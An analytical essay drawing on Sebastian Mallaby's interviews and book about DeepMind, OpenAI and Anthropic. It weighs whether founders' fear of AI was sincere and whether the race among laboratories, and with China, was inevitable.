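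Fear and ambition can also appear in the same remark. A founder who compares AI with the atomic bomb admits that the work is dangerous and also claims that it is historic. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had meant to be tactful about this comparison, but the founders brought it up themselves. Altman mentions that he shares a birthday with Oppenheimer, though Mallaby did not interview Altman, so his report of the remark is second-hand. Hassabis pointed out that DeepMind's first office was near the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

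### Four claims about fear

People often say the founders started their laboratories because they were afraid of AI. This claim can mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The fear was sincere | Private writings, costly choices, early spending on safety staff |
| It caused the founding | Whether the founder already wanted to build AI, and why donors paid |
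| It helped recruit researchers | What recruits heard, and what they gave up to join |
| It justified speed | Whether going faster would actually have lowered the risk |

Legg's early writings are still the best evidence of his sincerity. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby tells the podcaster Ferriss (2026) about a video of a 2009 lecture by Legg. Legg smiles as he explains that machines may do things people cannot control, and when someone asks how to stop them, he giggles and repeats the question. Mallaby thinks people laugh at the idea of annihilation because it is absurd. The laughter suggests that Legg found the danger fascinating as well as frightening, but it does not prove that he was pretending.

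A founder's sacrifice is good evidence of his motives only if the reason for it is clear. As a teenager, Hassabis turned down a cheque from a games company, worth more than $1 million in today's money, to study computer science at Cambridge. This supports Mallaby's view, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that his goal is "scientific enlightenment, not money or power", but it doesn't show whether fear also motivated him. The reason for refusing Facebook's offer is also less clear than it seems, since Mallaby says Hassabis visited Zuckerberg mainly to put pressure on Google.

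OpenAI's 2016 tax return does not show what it spent on safety, and a low figure would not prove that its founders were insincere. Mallaby tells Mounk that a company gains from safety because customers want a product they can trust, but much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Even an owner who worries about safety therefore has a reason to spend too little on it. Mallaby suggests requiring laboratories to set aside perhaps 20% of the cost of each large training run for safety research.

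A founder can be sincerely afraid of a technology he would have built anyway. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was about 17. Thiel told Mallaby that people like Hassabis have one company in them, and that Hassabis's was to build AGI. Mallaby adds that Hassabis would have built it at a university if he could. Fear may have shaped how Hassabis ran DeepMind, but it probably did not make him start it. Fear is more likely to have caused OpenAI's founding, because Musk was afraid and his money was essential. But one donor's fear may have been enough, and the others could have joined for quite different reasons.

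Safety talk can attract sincere recruits even if the person using it does not believe it. Mallaby says the founders won over Sutskever partly by presenting OpenAI as the virtuous small laboratory and Google as the profit-seeking one. OpenAI also paid him very well. Brockman's emails about appearing neutral support the idea that the founders chose their language with recruits in mind.

Concern about AI safety later affected where people chose to work. *Gods and Demons* describes online forums where effective altruists urged one another to work at OpenAI and DeepMind as watchdogs. The new arrivals helped OpenAI replace the safety staff who had left for Anthropic, and many other effective altruists joined Anthropic. Mallaby thinks Anthropic's safety culture also helps it keep employees who would leave other laboratories for higher pay.

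Fear does not by itself justify hurrying. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it builds AGI first, and its careless rival has a 20% chance. Hurrying raises the careful laboratory's chance of being first from 30% to 60%. This lowers the overall risk by 3 percentage points, which is the 30-point gain multiplied by the 10-point difference in safety. But hurrying also leaves less time to make the machine safe. If that adds more than 3 points to the overall risk, hurrying makes things worse.

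These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where the argument is weak. A founder who overestimates his own caution will also overestimate the benefit of winning. If both laboratories hurry, neither may get ahead, but the extra risk remains.

People can also fear AI and still build it without claiming that their work makes anyone safer. A review in The Wire retells a conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI to become a weapon against ordinary people. Hinton was worried about misuse rather than machines escaping human control. When Bostrom asked why he was still working on AI, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

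### Was a race inevitable?

Mallaby is inclined to think nobody could have prevented a race. Hassabis had hoped a single laboratory would build AGI, and Mallaby told Faster, Please! that "in retrospect, it's crazy". The summary of Mallaby's interview with Effron, in *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*, says Hassabis now sees safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone might be better off if all the laboratories slowed down, but none wants to do it alone.

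The case for inevitability has four premises:

1. Once AI worked, several groups would have the skill and money to build it.
2. Those groups would not trust one another enough to join forces.
3. No laboratory could slow down alone without another overtaking it.
4. Governments would not slow them all down, because they feared losing to China.

There is good evidence that several groups could have built powerful AI. Mallaby says the world's serious believers in AGI could fit into one San Francisco conference in 2010 because AI did not work yet. By 2014, before anyone had proposed OpenAI, four large companies were already competing for deep learning researchers. Even the Manhattan Project, which was Hassabis's model, gave the United States a nuclear monopoly for only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

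The lack of trust depended much more on particular people. Nothing about neural networks required Altman to propose a rival laboratory or Musk to pay for it. Mallaby's own account supports this objection, because he says Musk needed a new plan after failing to buy DeepMind and Altman then suggested one. If either had acted differently, Google might have faced no rival laboratory of that kind for several years.

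Different people broke away from OpenAI a few years later to start Anthropic, but that split was not independent of the first. Amodei and his colleagues were at OpenAI because Altman and Musk had founded it, and without it they might never have started a company together. This weakens one answer Mallaby could give, that their departure shows distrust was likely to split any group working on something so powerful.

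Google's behaviour is evidence against the idea that no laboratory could go slowly. Metz says in Wharton's interview that Google had the talent and computers it needed but held back its chatbots, partly because it feared for its reputation. OpenAI had less to lose and released ChatGPT. Mallaby writes that it rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. A rush caused by a false rumour is hard to call inevitable, but it does show that OpenAI already thought it was in a race.

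### How China became a reason

Mallaby writes in his book that competition with China made it "almost impossible" to restrain the race among American companies, though he may be reporting Hassabis's view. Competition with China cannot explain how the rivalry between the laboratories began, because in 2015 Altman and Musk were worried about Google and DeepMind. The American government restricted exports of advanced chips to China later, in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its American rivals with a strong model in early 2025. Competition with China better explains why governments did not slow the race once it had started.

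Some people in the industry think the United States needs to stay ahead for only a short time. The head of one laboratory, whom Mallaby would not name, told him that by 2028 each model would write the next one, progress would become nearly vertical, and whoever was ahead would have won. Mallaby told Ferriss that he disagreed, because the winner would still have to build data centres and power stations and get companies to use the system, which would give others time to catch up. The one exception he allowed was that a government might use the first such system to break into its rival's networks.

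Mallaby also doubts that China would refuse to discuss safety. Former Biden administration officials had told him that the subject would not come up there, but researchers and executives raised it unprompted during his eight-day visit in March 2026. The officials answer that such people do not speak for the Chinese government, and eight days of meetings arranged by his publisher cannot settle the matter. Mallaby cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and says that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was just as hard to negotiate with. Khrushchev had lost power four years before the treaty, but the treaty does show that hostile countries can agree on limits while continuing to compete.

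These views weaken Mallaby's own case for inevitability. If being first is not decisive and China might negotiate, governments could have slowed the race. He also told Faster, Please! that regulation is practical because data centres are too large to hide. His interviews support the narrower claim that the companies could not have avoided a race by themselves.

The case for inevitability would be stronger if new evidence showed that Google had already set a date for releasing a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared, or that other donors had been ready to fund a rival laboratory without Musk. It would be weaker if Google had planned to keep waiting, or if laboratories had been close to an agreement before one of them backed out. On China, the most useful evidence would be records from before 2022 of someone rejecting a proposed slowdown. If they cited China, that would support Mallaby's argument.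 If they cited Google or Microsoft, China would look more like a reason that people adopted later.
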